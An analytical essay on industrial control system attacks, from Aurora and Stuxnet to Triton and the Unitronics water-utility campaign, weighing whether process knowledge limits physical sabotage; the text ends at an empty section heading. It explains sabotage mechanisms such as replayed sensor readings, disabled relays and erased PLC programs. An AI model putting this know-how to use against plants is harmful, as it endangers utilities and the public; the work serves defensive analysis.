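# Simple cyberattacks with physical effects: what they show about the knowledge needed to damage industrial plants

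## The claim that knowledge of the process is the bottleneck

Operational technology (OT), which engineers also call industrial control systems (ICS), consists of the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the burners of a district heating plant or the compressors behind a row of supermarket freezers. An intruder in OT can steal or erase data, as in an office network, but can also stop a pump, open a valve or change a temperature. The study of such attacks has become a specialism between computer security and process engineering.

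Many specialists in industrial cybersecurity hold that breaking in is the easy part, and that attackers mostly lack the understanding of the industrial process they would need to wreck it. Since 2023, a run of low-sophistication attacks has called this view into question. "Low-sophistication" describes the method, which relies on exposed devices, weak passwords, known flaws or ordinary vendor tools. The attacker may still be highly skilled. These attacks have stopped pumps, cut heating, locked operators out of their controls and, in 2026, spoiled food in supermarkets. Either the specialists were wrong, or the attacks show only that disruption is easy while destruction is still hard. Judging between these explanations requires some understanding of how automatic control works.

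### How a control loop works

A household thermostat has most of the parts of an industrial control loop. A sensor measures the temperature of the room. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, the temperature the occupant has chosen. If the room is too cold, the controller turns on the boiler through a switch or valve, called the actuator because it acts on the physical world. The room warms, the measurement rises, and the controller turns the boiler off again. Industrial loops follow the same cycle. Marina Krotofil, then a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, and her colleagues describe it in *Rocking the pocket book* (Krotofil, Isakov et al., 2015), a white paper on attacking chemical plants. The controller calculates the offset between the setpoint and the measurement, then sends the actuator a correction that brings the process closer to the setpoint. With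 a setpoint of 20 degrees and a reading of 17, the offset is 3 degrees, so the thermostat runs the heating.

The boiler also has a cut-out, outside the loop, that shuts off the burner if the water gets too hot, whatever the thermostat setting. This is independent protection, meaning a relief valve, cut-out, safety controller or manual control that works regardless of the commands the main controller receives. Someone who turns the thermostat up to 35 degrees can overheat the house and run up the gas bill. To burst the boiler, they would also have to defeat the cut-out, which they can't do from the thermostat.

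Suppose a pump fills a water tank that is three metres deep, and the setpoint is two metres. A level sensor reports to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates pumps, valves, heaters or motors. The PLC starts the pump when the level falls and stops it when the level recovers. Staff watch the level on an operator screen, or human-machine interface (HMI), where they can also change the setpoint or run the pump by hand. A float switch near the rim cuts power to the pump if the water reaches it, and it works independently of the PLC.

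An intruder who reaches the PLC or the screen can raise the setpoint above the rim, run the pump by hand, feed the PLC a false low reading or simply stop the controller. If the float switch works, the first three end with a full tank and an idle pump. If there is no float switch, the tank eventually overflows. If it has room for another 10 cubic metres and the pump delivers 20 cubic metres an hour more than consumers draw, the overflow begins after half an hour, and somebody may look at the screen before then. But as Krotofil and colleagues point out, a safety shutdown that comes minutes later cannot prevent damage that takes seconds.

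A real plant has many such loops, and they affect one another. Raising the temperature in a vessel usually raises the pressure. Turning off a pump can raise the pressure in the pipe upstream. So an intruder who alters one value alters others, often without knowing which, and this can make the attack fail or do more damage than he intended.

### Disruption, damage and engineered destruction

Disruption means that the process stops or runs wrongly, but staff can restore it without replacing anything physical. For example, an intruder stops a water pump, and taps run dry until an operator drives out and restarts it. Damage means that someone must throw away or replace goods, controllers or machines. Engineered destruction is damage to machinery that the attacker causes on purpose, by driving the process past what the equipment and its protections can bear. For example, an attacker might find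 out how long the pump can run dry, disable the switch that would have stopped it, and let it run until it fails. If the attacker instead changed settings at random and happened to ruin the pump, that would be damage but not engineered destruction.

The terms "disruption" and "damage" do not rank attacks by seriousness. Leaving a city without heating in midwinter counts as disruption, though it is more serious than forcing a utility to scrap one cheap controller, which counts as damage. Damage can also occur without any machine breaking. Krotofil and colleagues distinguish equipment damage from production damage, in which the attacker leaves the plant intact but spoils its product. They illustrate the stakes with the price of paracetamol, which they give as 1 euro per kilogram at 98 per cent purity, 5 euros at 99 per cent and 8,205 euros at 100 per cent. A slight loss of control over the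 process could cost the maker of the purest grade nearly all of its product's value.

### Who makes the claim, and on what grounds

To do serious physical harm, an attacker needs access to the control system, a way to give it commands, and knowledge of how the process will respond. The bottleneck claim is that knowledge is the scarcest of the three. This means both that attackers need the knowledge and that few of them have it. Researchers argue mainly that the knowledge is necessary. It is harder to establish that few attackers have it, and people usually infer this from how rarely such attacks succeed.

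The best-known phrasing comes from the abstract of a conference talk, Krotofil and Larsen's *What You Always Wanted and Now Can* (2015): "breaking into the system is not the same as breaking the system." In the white paper of the same year, Krotofil and colleagues argue that an attacker without detailed knowledge will probably achieve little beyond nuisance, since someone who blindly overheats a tank will most likely just trigger the emergency shutdown and the relief valves. They add that an attacker can't apply the knowledge of one plant everywhere, because ten chemical engineers asked to design a talcum powder plant might produce ten very different processes, with different pumps and valves and therefore different pipes, holding tanks and control loops. They call reconstructing that layout the hardest and slowest part of an attack. Much of this argument, though, assumes that the plant has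 relief valves and keeps them in working order. The white paper's case study is a simulated vinyl acetate plant, so it doesn't show how well real sites protect themselves.

Green, Krotofil and Abbasi coined the term "process comprehension" in their 2017 paper *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*. They used it to mean an understanding of the characteristics and components on which the safe delivery of a service depends. More loosely, it means knowing how a physical process behaves, how its controls affect it and what would make it fail. They built a small water rig with commercial controllers and set themselves the modest goal of moving water from one tank into another until the second flooded, without anybody noticing.

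Even this required a lot of information. They had to know which pump and valve to use, and under what conditions the controller's program would allow both to run. They also had to know that check valves blocked flow in some directions, which the piping diagram shows but the controller's program often doesn't. To stay hidden, they had to know which readings the operator would see and what normal values looked like. The first tank also had an additional level sensor, which reported to a separate unit that alerted staff off site. No single source contained all of this information. A copy of the controller's program from an engineer's laptop included comments naming the valves, but a copy taken directly from the controller could, in the worst case, have no names at all, making it extremely difficult to interpret. Green and colleagues concluded that an attacker without detailed knowledge would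 be unlikely to get past "obvious, noticeable, immediately detectable disruption", and that attackers have to learn the process afresh at each facility.

The experiment shows which facts a hidden attack draws on, but not how few people could collect them. Its designers knew the rig, did not address how an attacker would get into the network, and did not set a novice the same task. A large share of the effort also went into hiding the attack. An attacker who does not mind being seen can ignore the operator's readings and the additional sensor, and needs to know only about the pump, the valve and the conditions for running them. A well-labelled operator screen may display much of that. Green and colleagues themselves observe that an intruder at the screen can use it to run the process just as an authorised employee would.

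*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (2015), by Michael Assante and Robert Lee, reaches a similar position by examining the attacker's timetable. A kill chain is a list of steps an attacker must complete, and the defender has a chance to intervene at each one. Assante and Lee, both instructors at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, adapted an earlier list written for office networks and divided it into two stages.

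The first stage resembles espionage. The attacker researches the target, prepares a way in, gets in, sets up a reliable channel for commands, and then explores the network and copies out engineering documents. In the second stage, which can come months or years later, the attacker uses those documents to develop a capability for that particular installation, tests it on similar or identical equipment, which may mean buying the hardware, and then delivers and executes it. Assante and Lee hold that attackers must become "intimately aware" of the process and of the engineering decisions behind its controls and safety systems to cause significant effects on the process or its equipment. They consider simple disruption far easier than manipulating the process in a designed way.

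One of Assante and Lee's two case studies is Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges in Iran and went through both stages. The other is Havex, which collected data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years. Nobody had documented an attack that followed from it. Havex fits the idea that access alone does not produce destruction, but it fits equally well if the attackers were spies who never meant to destroy anything. They remark that espionage is often worth more to an attacker than sabotage.

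They also say that an attacker can skip the espionage stage if a company has connected its controllers directly to the internet. Their model implies that such an attacker also skips the stage of learning how the plant works. Attacks on exposed controllers are therefore a fairly direct test of the bottleneck claim, because gaining access takes almost no effort and the attacker has had little occasion to study the plant.

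The argument from distance still appears in recent work. *Webs of Deception* (Niskin, 2025) notes that the people who maintain a plant often live near it, whereas a foreign attacker has to discover and map it through a screen on the other side of the world.

The claim returned to the news in August 2026, when the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky reviewed the attacks that researchers had made public in the second quarter. Its report, *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2026), calls many recent attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy". The main example is ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli desalination and water treatment plants. It deletes itself because of a mistake in its check of which country it is running in, and its routine for raising chlorine levels only adds a fixed block of text to a configuration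 file.

They place fast16, a program from 2005 that silently falsified engineering simulations, at the other extreme. Part of it acted only when a simulated explosion compressed a material beyond 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density that suggests the uranium or plutonium of a nuclear weapon. They single out one exception to the generally clumsy attacks of the second quarter of 2026, an attack on an Israeli food plant in which the attackers showed "considerable understanding" of industrial refrigeration.

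Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, a news article on the Kaspersky review, states this claim most bluntly. It argues that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, while knowledge of the machinery is "the scarce ingredient". The article is right that commands are easy to send. Modbus, a 1979 protocol for reading and writing values on controllers, does not in its common form check who is sending a request, and the FrostyGoop malware used it against heating controllers in Lviv in 2024. But the article goes too far when it attributes the whole difference between the food plant and ZionSiphon to domain knowledge. ZionSiphon deletes itself because of a programming error that someone with a perfect grasp of desalination could also have made. The half-written chlorine routine is better evidence of ignorance, though whoever wrote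 it may simply not have finished.

Help Net Security also claims that the wish to destroy a plant is common and only the know-how is rare. In a 2021 post, reprinted by HSToday as *Crimes of Opportunity*, analysts at the security firm Mandiant agreed that producing a predictable effect on a process is often difficult, but they found that most of the people breaking into exposed equipment had no interest in a specific physical outcome and targeted whatever they could find online. If that is right, a long run of harmless break-ins is weak evidence of what the intruders could have done had they tried. The know-how also may not stay rare, since Kaspersky ICS CERT expects that AI tools will soon make up for what today's attackers do not know.

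### Knowledge of the product and knowledge of the plant

"Knowledge" covers at least two things besides process comprehension. Product knowledge is knowing how one model of controller works, wherever it is installed. The intruders who defaced Unitronics controllers at American water utilities in 2023 needed to understand the controller but not the waterworks it was connected to. Plant knowledge is knowing how one site is built, wired, protected and operated. For example, the additional level sensor on Green and colleagues' first tank would not be in any product manual or textbook on water supply.

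The difference matters because product knowledge is easy to reuse. Someone can buy the device, read the manual, practise at home and then apply what they learned at every site with the same model. Green and colleagues acknowledge that their simplest attack, which cuts off a remote unit's communications, might spread across an organisation that uses the same device throughout. Process comprehension is partly reusable. A refrigeration engineer's general understanding of compressors applies at other sites, even if the valve settings differ.

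### Three versions of the claim

Writers often run together three claims of very different strength.

The any-effect version holds that an attacker needs to understand the process to produce any physical effect. A single well-documented case of an intruder stopping a pump without understanding the process would refute it. None of the specialists above defends this version. Green and colleagues set opportunistic disruption aside from the start, and Assante and Lee warn that merely scanning a control network can accidentally disable communication cards. The any-effect version needs a separate name mainly because it is so easy to refute, and a stopped pump would not refute the other versions of the bottleneck claim.

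The damage version of the claim is that attackers who don't understand the process can interrupt a plant but will not make it lose goods or equipment. Krotofil and colleagues' remark about nuisance comes close to this. So does a finding by Mandiant's analysts, reported by HSToday in 2021, that none of the incidents they discussed appeared to have had a significant physical impact. Spoiled goods or replaced equipment would count against this version if the attacker knew only the product or plainly chose values blindly.

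*Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (December 2025) is a joint warning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies in the United States and more than a dozen other countries. In the passages that Cybersecurity Dive quotes, the agencies describe groups "frequently misunderstanding the processes they aim to disrupt", but still list physical damage among the results. Taken at face value, this refutes the general claim that attackers must understand a process to cause damage. Whether a narrower claim still holds depends on what broke and whether the site had any independent protection. Damage at an unprotected site would not rule out the claim that attackers who don't understand the process cannot damage a well-protected one. A controller whose software an intruder has ruined beyond repair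 is also a difficult case. It counts as damage because the owner must replace the controller, but an intruder can cause it with knowledge of the product and no understanding of the process.

The remaining version, the destruction version, is that nobody can deliberately wreck machinery without understanding both the process and the particular plant. Assante and Lee come closest to this when they write of "reliable or predictable physical destruction". Its supporters point to Stuxnet and to Triton, malware that targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant. Evidence against it would be an attacker deliberately breaking a machine without ever having studied the site, or a single tool breaking machines at several dissimilar sites without adaptation.

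The claim that knowledge of the process is the bottleneck risks becoming circular. Analysts seldom know what attackers knew, so they tend to infer it from the result, for example by concluding that an attacker who made a compressor fail must have understood compressors. If every success counts as proof of knowledge, no success can count against the claim. The evidence of knowledge has to be independent of the damage, such as stolen drawings, signs of testing, or a set of changes too well coordinated to be luck. Damage alone doesn't prove intent either, but a choice of target or a public threat can show that the attacker meant to break something.

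### What to ask of each case

Five questions help determine how relevant an incident is to these versions of the claim. The first is what the attacker changed, which could be a setpoint, an alarm limit, a controller's program or a password. Someone who changes only the password locks out the staff without altering the process.

The question is what minimum knowledge the attacker needed for that change to have its effect. A trained engineer can carry out a crude attack, and an analyst who looks only at that engineer's skills will overestimate what the method requires.

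An account of an attack should separate the outcome from what the attacker announced or intended, and classify that outcome as disruption, damage or engineered destruction. It should also identify what limited the harm, such as a relief valve opening, staff switching to manual control, or someone happening to be looking at the screen. If a float switch prevented a flood, that shows the switch worked, but not whether the attacker knew it was there.

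Accounts of these incidents may also be unreliable, because victims have reasons to understate them and hacktivists who post videos of operator screens have reasons to exaggerate them. On-site investigators may see more than either, but Assante and Lee noted in 2015 that industrial operators had little visibility into their own networks and that forensic evidence after a break-in was sparse. Where the attacker's video is the only source, even the claim that anything physical happened may be unproven.

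## Attacks designed to damage machinery, 2007 to 2022

The bottleneck claim rests largely on a few operations whose makers meant, or seem to have meant, to break equipment. The first was a test in which American engineers wrecked their own generator. The later ones were attacks on an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, a Ukrainian substation, a Saudi petrochemical plant and an Iranian steelworks.

Besides product knowledge and plant knowledge, these operations drew on knowledge of the protocol and the physics. An attacker needs to know the protocol to get a device to accept commands. Knowing the physics, which is the core of process comprehension, means knowing how the machine will respond and what will break it. If the claim is right, attacks that fell short should have failed mostly because the attackers didn't know enough about the physics or the plant.

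### The Aurora generator test, 2007

A generator on an alternating-current grid has to turn in step with the grid. Operators match its frequency, voltage and phase to the grid's before a circuit breaker, in effect a large switch, connects the two. A protective relay measures current and voltage and opens the breaker when it detects a fault. If someone opens the breaker without cause, the generator starts to drift out of step. If the breaker then closes, the grid abruptly forces the heavy rotor back into step, which strains the shaft and its couplings.

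In March 2007, staff at Idaho National Laboratory did this deliberately to a 27-ton generator for the US Department of Homeland Security. *Aurora* (Waltman), an article based on 840 pages of released government files, reports that the test lasted three minutes, took almost a year to plan and was part of a project that cost more than two million dollars. Film of the test shows the machine jolting and throwing off small pieces of its coupling. *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability* (Zeller, 2011) reports that the testers repeated the reconnection more than a dozen times, until white smoke filled the room. Instruments reportedly recorded up to five times the normal torque. The diesel engine that drove the generator was beyond repair and was scrapped.

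The test was designed to cause damage, and it used an effect that power engineers had long understood, which is that connecting machines out of step damages them. In Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020), the engineer Joe Weiss quotes an industry participant in the test who thought "any competent power system protection engineer" could do the same, given access and the desire. Accounts differ on whether the attack involved programming. An account in Gizmodo credits 21 lines of malicious code, while Wired puts the number at 30. Weiss, citing the test's designer, says there were none, because the testers used a laptop and the relay's existing functions. If he is right, the test required knowledge of electrical engineering and hardly any software skill.

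Knowledge of the plant mattered more. Zeller, who worked for the relay manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, writes that an attacker must understand the local power system and its connections, choose a suitable breaker and act when the load on the system makes the machine vulnerable. The testers had this information because they had set up the installation. Zeller also complains that the demonstration treated the barriers to access as trivial. But he concedes in a companion paper, *Myth or Reality* (2011), that someone operating a breaker by hand, without trying to time it, could still damage a generator through repeated bad reconnections. Precise knowledge therefore makes damage more likely, but crude switching may sometimes be enough.

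A more important disagreement is over whether the testers disabled protective equipment. Many relays have a synchronism check, which refuses to close a breaker when the two sides are out of step. Zeller says that the testers disabled this check as part of the simulated attack, and that the site also lacked vibration switches and a limit on the engine's speed. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* (2013) says that the testers disabled no such equipment and that the attack works because ordinary protection reacts too slowly. Both sides have a commercial or professional interest in the dispute. Zeller's employer makes relays, and Weiss and his three co-authors on the magazine article worked on or supported a programme to install extra protective hardware.

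In Zeller's account, the attacker also needs to know the product well enough to get into the relay and remove a safeguard, while in the magazine's account he can leave the safeguards alone. Neither account describes independent protection like a boiler's cut-out, since the testers attacked the generator through the relay that was supposed to protect it.

The argument over Aurora is still unsettled. Weiss quotes a 2019 report by the industrial security company Dragos, which judged that causing an Aurora-like effect by directly manipulating equipment was "either extremely difficult, or outright impossible". He and two colleagues again defended the view that the threat is real in October 2025 (Energy Central, 2025). The test did show that people who already have access and know the site can wreck a large machine with commands alone.

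### Stuxnet, found in 2010

Stuxnet's makers had to learn from outside about a secret plant at Natanz, Iran. The plant enriched uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in thousands of centrifuges, grouped into cascades of 164. The centrifuges were an old, unreliable design, so Iran's engineers built a protection system that let the plant keep running when individual centrifuges failed. Valves isolated any centrifuge that began to vibrate. If isolating a centrifuge raised the gas pressure, exhaust valves released the excess.

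The most detailed public account of the attack is *To Kill a Centrifuge*, by the German control-system specialist Ralph Langner (2013). He combined an analysis of the code with a study of the plant that drew heavily on control-room footage broadcast by Iranian television. He found two separate attack routines, designed to damage the same rotors in different ways.

The older routine dates from 2007 or earlier and used the centrifuges' protection system to attack them. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so that operators saw nothing wrong and no alarms went off. It then closed the valves through which gas left the cascade, while more gas kept flowing in. Separate small controllers operated the exhaust valves, which would normally have relieved the pressure. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware falsified the calibration of the pressure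 sensors, so that these controllers received normal readings at any pressure and never opened the valves.

The routine also monitored the centrifuges and stopped before causing catastrophic damage. If the pressure had risen far enough for the gas to solidify, hundreds of centrifuges would have broken at the same time, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Langner concludes that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early and the failures to look like more of Iran's usual bad luck.

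The newer routine, from 2009, was much simpler. Langner calls the older one an order of magnitude more complex. The newer routine ran the rotors about a third faster than normal for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up, which forced them through speeds at which they vibrate and can crack. It did not replay false readings or interfere with the protection system.

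Stuxnet's makers had all four kinds of knowledge. They could communicate with the plant's field devices, and they attacked the controllers through legitimate features of the Siemens products rather than unknown flaws. They knew how many centrifuges stood in each stage and which pressure sensors they had to deceive. They understood how pressure and speed stress a rotor. Langner argues that they must have tested the attack on a working cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently. No public document confirms that such a test rig existed, but the argument is persuasive. The close fit between the code and the plant is also evidence of the makers' knowledge, regardless of how much damage the attack caused.

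The extent of the damage Stuxnet caused is less certain than its reputation suggests. Outsiders don't know how many controllers the malware infected, and Langner notes that the troubles visible in inspectors' reports from 2009 could in theory have had another cause. He estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by about two years. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running some 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so even destroying every running machine would not have ended enrichment. The plant knowledge behind the attack also went out of date, because Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each cascade. Any such change would have made the older routine useless.

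The sabotage program fast16, which researchers disclosed in 2026, shows comparable expertise but targeted simulation software rather than machinery. It spread through Windows networks and, according to Help Net Security, had three ways of corrupting calculations, one of which altered only a calculation used for high explosives. Its makers kept adding support for other versions of the simulation packages, which Kaspersky ICS CERT takes as a sign that they used it in practice.

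### The Kyiv substation, December 2016

On 17 December 2016, an attack on a transmission substation cut power to part of Kyiv. Teaching notes from LMU (2026) put the loss at about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the city's consumption, for one hour. *Anatomy of an attack* (2018), a conference paper on the malware used, describes a relatively brief blackout at one substation and calls the direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what the malware could have done. A year earlier, intruders had cut power elsewhere in Ukraine for up to six hours without using malware to operate the equipment.

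The security company ESET named the 2016 malware Industroyer, and Dragos named it CrashOverride. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017) describes it as a framework that its makers could use against grids in other countries. Its modules sent commands to grid equipment using protocols common to such equipment. Knowledge of these protocols carries over from one grid to another, unlike the knowledge of a single cascade built into Stuxnet. Another component erased files to slow recovery. The joint analysis by E-ISAC and SANS also lists a denial-of-service tool, which makes a device stop responding.

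This tool targeted protective relays made by Siemens and changed how analysts saw the attack. In a later white paper, Dragos argued that the blackout was only the first step. With the breakers open and their computers wiped, the operators would try to restore power by hand. If the relays had stopped responding, nothing would have interrupted a dangerous current when power returned to the lines. In an article reposted by the Information Professionals Association, the analyst Joe Slowik said the attackers were trying to create conditions that would physically damage the transmission station. SecurityWeek reports that he also thought they had hoped for wider outages.

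That step failed because the tool sent its messages to the wrong network addresses, apparently through a programming error, so the relays never received them and kept working. Understanding the physics could not have made up for this error. The attackers do seem to have known that a grid without relays is fragile and that operators would hurry to re-energise it, a fairly sophisticated idea. But nobody can say whether the plan would have worked with the correct addresses. Disabling a relay does not damage anything by itself, so the returning current would also have had to exceed what the equipment could bear, and the operators might have noticed the disabled relays first.

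The evidence of intent is also indirect. Slowik inferred it from the attackers' choice of tools and the order in which they used them. Attackers who only wanted to prolong the blackout might also have disabled relays, but an intent to wreck equipment better explains why they would do that last. Weiss reasons similarly about the 2015 attack. The attackers controlled the breakers and could have reclosed them to cause an Aurora event, so he infers that they chose to hold back. They may just as well have lacked the knowledge or never thought of it.

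### Triton at a Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017

One of the main independent protections in a large chemical plant is its safety instrumented system, a separate set of controllers that shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. Triton was the first publicly known malware built to attack such a system. It targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controller at a plant that E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh.

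Triton led to a safe shutdown of the plant, which this report classes as disruption, although the attack is often described as a near-disaster. Schneider's Andrew Kling said in Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric* (2018) that a mistake in the malware tripped the safety controller, which took the process to a safe state. He added that a real attack "probably never took place". In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, he dates the mistake to 4 August. A US defence review, *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), also reports that the plant shut down safely, and says the controller began the shutdown when a check on its code failed.

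The August shutdown was the second. The plant had tripped in June, and Schneider Electric mistook that for an equipment failure, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the August trip, told a conference that the June inquiry had been too narrow and had missed a chance to find the intruders, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019). The intruders therefore kept their access for about two more months after their first visible failure.

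The attackers had put a lot of work into understanding the safety controller. They worked out how engineers' computers communicate with it and wrote code to run inside it. McMillan's *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* reports that Krotofil, by then an analyst at the security company FireEye, dated the earliest code to June 2016 and thought the research had begun months before that. Kling believed the attackers had then developed the malware over several weeks with access to the plant's own safety system. The plant had allegedly left the controller in a mode that permits reprogramming, so one safeguard may have been missing. The security company Nozomi Networks, cited by Hydrocarbon Engineering, has argued that Triton may have been easier to develop than people believed.

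The attackers set off the controller's internal checks when they altered it, either because they didn't know the product well enough or because they didn't apply their knowledge carefully enough. Assante and Lee's model includes a stage for testing on identical equipment, and the attackers either skipped that stage or tested too little.

It is unknown whether the attackers understood the chemistry. To make the plant explode after disabling its safety system, they would also have had to push the process into a dangerous state, normally through the main control system, and investigators had found no payload that would do so. The attackers may have prepared one and lost their chance to use it, they may not have started on it, or they may have wanted to keep the ability in reserve. Triton offers little support for the destruction version of the claim, although supporters often cite it, because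 the attack failed before it tested the attackers' understanding of the process.

### Khouzestan Steel, 2022

In June 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked three Iranian steelmakers. It published what appeared to be security-camera footage from one of them, Khouzestan Steel. In the film, workers leave an area of the plant, and a machine then spills glowing metal onto the floor and starts a fire. The group said it had taken care not to hurt anyone. The company said it had stopped the attack in time and that its production lines were undamaged.

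If the film is genuine and the group caused the spill, this may be the clearest case since Stuxnet of attackers breaking industrial equipment on purpose. But no independent investigator has published an account of what the intruders changed in the plant's controls, what they knew beforehand or what the company had to replace. The malware that outside researchers examined erased data on ordinary computers, which would not by itself spill molten steel. The film doesn't prove that the group caused the spill, since spills and fires also happen in steelworks by accident.

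It is therefore impossible to say how much each kind of knowledge contributed. The pause until the workers had left suggests that the attackers were watching the cameras and knew what was about to happen, which would require some knowledge of the plant and the process. The physical step might still have been simple, because stopping or moving one machine at the wrong moment could spill metal that was already molten, without the modelling that went into Stuxnet. The group's public claim is good evidence that it wanted credit for damage, but much weaker evidence of how it caused any.

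### Sufficient and necessary knowledge

The destruction version of the bottleneck claim is that specialist knowledge is necessary to break a machine. Successful attacks by well-informed people can't establish this, because they show only that such knowledge, along with access, is sufficient. Someone who knew less might also have succeeded, just as a burglar who opens a door with a full set of locksmith's tools might have managed with a crowbar.

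Even at Natanz, much of the knowledge in Stuxnet's older attack routine was not necessary for breaking centrifuges. That routine required a detailed understanding of the plant's valves, sensors and pressure controllers. The newer one attacked the same rotors by changing their speed. It still required knowledge of the rotors and drives, but the attackers evidently decided that they could manage without most of the rest.

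Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went on hiding the attack. An attacker who wants publicity can save that money. He also needs less knowledge, because destroying a centrifuge outright takes less knowledge than shortening its life unnoticed, as Stuxnet was designed to do.

Langner also argues that Natanz was an unusually difficult target. Power stations, substations and chemical plants use standard products from a few vendors, often in similar configurations. An engineer who knows the control system at one power station can apply most of that knowledge at another with the same system. An attacker could therefore accept a cruder, less reliable attack that can be used at many sites. On this view, the Natanz attack required nation-state resources, but damaging infrastructure in general does not.

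In 2013, Langner expected that copycat attacks would almost certainly follow. The next two operations in this series, in 2016 and 2017, did not destroy any equipment, though the attackers were well resourced. That suggests he underestimated the difficulty, but it doesn't confirm the bottleneck claim, because neither attack visibly failed through ignorance of the physics. One sent messages to the wrong addresses, and the other tripped a controller that the attackers had studied for months. In both cases the immediate obstacle was getting specialised software to work the first time on somebody else's equipment.

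These cases may be a biased sample, which would weaken them as evidence against the claim. Attackers who don't understand a process may give up before they launch anything, leaving no failed attack to examine. If a lack of physics knowledge stops most people at the start, the few who go ahead will be those who have it, and they will fail for other reasons. But nobody has observed these abandoned attacks, and attacks would also be rare if most capable attackers preferred espionage or feared retaliation.

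Aurora is relevant to the other half of the claim, that few people have the knowledge. It supports the view that an attacker must understand something about the machine, since nobody would think of reconnecting a generator out of step without knowing why this damages it. But if any competent protection engineer knows this, the knowledge is common within a profession that employs people all over the world. The combination of that training with access to a suitable breaker and a willingness to do harm may be rare.

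How much an attacker needs to know also depends on the target's defences. Most of the ingenuity in the older Stuxnet routine went into dealing with the protection system at Natanz, the relay tool in Kyiv was built only to remove protection, and Triton's makers spent months on a safety controller. An attacker could skip that work if the machine had no such protection, but would still have to know which change would break it. The intruder who destroyed compressors at an Israeli food plant in May 2026 evidently had that knowledge, which a working refrigeration engineer might already have.

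## Internet-exposed controllers at water utilities, 2023 and 2026

Stuxnet's makers needed years of work on a single plant. The intruders who reached controllers at American water utilities in 2023 and 2026 got into dozens of sites within days or weeks, too quickly to have studied many of them. They could because utilities and their contractors had left the controllers open to the internet, often with a factory-set password or none. The effect on the water supply is good evidence of what an intruder can do without knowing the plant.

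### The Unitronics campaign, November 2023 to January 2024

The Israeli company Unitronics makes Vision, a series of PLCs with built-in operator screens. Water utilities use them to control pressure and flow, and companies in energy, food manufacturing and healthcare use them too. Some carry another company's brand, so an owner may not know that Unitronics made them. Vision controllers shipped with a default password. An online search in early December 2023 found more than 200 of them connected to the internet in the United States and more than 1,700 worldwide, according to WHYY's *Pa. water authority one of several organizations breached by Iran-affiliated hackers*.

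A group calling itself CyberAv3ngers targeted these devices because they were Israeli. In *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), the FBI, CISA and their partners connect the group with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the same agencies have since tied it to the Guard's Cyber Electronic Command. Several of the group's earlier claims about Israeli infrastructure were false, and in the autumn of 2023 its Telegram channel mixed real attacks with invented ones. On 30 October it claimed to have hacked ten water treatment stations in Israel, but it isn't clear that it shut down any equipment there.

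The American break-ins began on 22 November. The operator screens showed a picture with the words "You have been hacked, down with Israel" and a declaration that all Israeli-made equipment was a legal target. Three days later, the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, a small utility in western Pennsylvania, found this message on a controller at a remote station that regulates water pressure for two nearby towns. WHYY reports that workers temporarily halted pumping there and that crews switched to manual operation. On this account, the staff stopped the pumps themselves, either as a precaution or because the controller no longer worked. The authority's chairman said federal officials had told him that the same group had breached four other utilities and an aquarium. The breach of an aquarium suggests that the group was working through a list of exposed Unitronics devices rather than choosing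 targets to harm a water supply.

The FBI and CISA later counted at least 75 compromised devices in the United States, including at least 34 in the water sector, probably in four waves that lasted until January 2024. The December search found about 200 devices, which suggests that the group compromised around a third of those exposed. This comparison is rough because some owners had presumably disconnected their controllers before the search.

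In December 2024, the agencies updated their advisory to describe much more interference than the screen vandalism that was first apparent. The attackers had replaced the programs that tell the controllers which sensors to read and which equipment to switch. Engineers write such programs in ladder logic, a graphical language that resembles a wiring diagram. The replacement program had no inputs or outputs, so a controller running it took no readings and operated nothing. The attackers also renamed the devices, made the software appear to be an older version and disabled functions that staff would have used for remote repairs. Staff could still recover a controller by matching the software version on their own computers or by resetting the device to its factory state, so nothing had to be thrown away and the campaign counts as disruption.

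An empty program works equally well against a pumping station, a bakery or an aquarium, because it contains no instructions specific to any of them. The attackers could write it without understanding the physical process, but they needed more product knowledge than the crude message on the screen suggested, since they prepared a separate program for each type of device, including older models.

The agencies also warn that, depending on how the device is set up, the same access could produce "more profound cyber-physical effects on processes and equipment". Somebody who can load an empty program can also load a harmful one, but writing a harmful one requires knowing which output runs which pump and what happens if that pump runs at the wrong time. The original program was the most convenient source of this information. The techniques that the agencies list do not include copying it before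 erasing it, so these attackers seem to have erased the information without keeping a copy.

The campaign also reportedly cut off the water supply of a small rural scheme in County Mayo, Ireland, for about two days in December 2023. The evidence comes from press reports rather than a published technical investigation. If the reports are right, the Irish residents were affected much more than the customers in Aliquippa. That would suggest the effect depended on conditions at the site, such as how soon someone who knew the pumps could reach them, rather than on what the attackers had learned about it.

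### Stolen programs and altered displays, from March 2026

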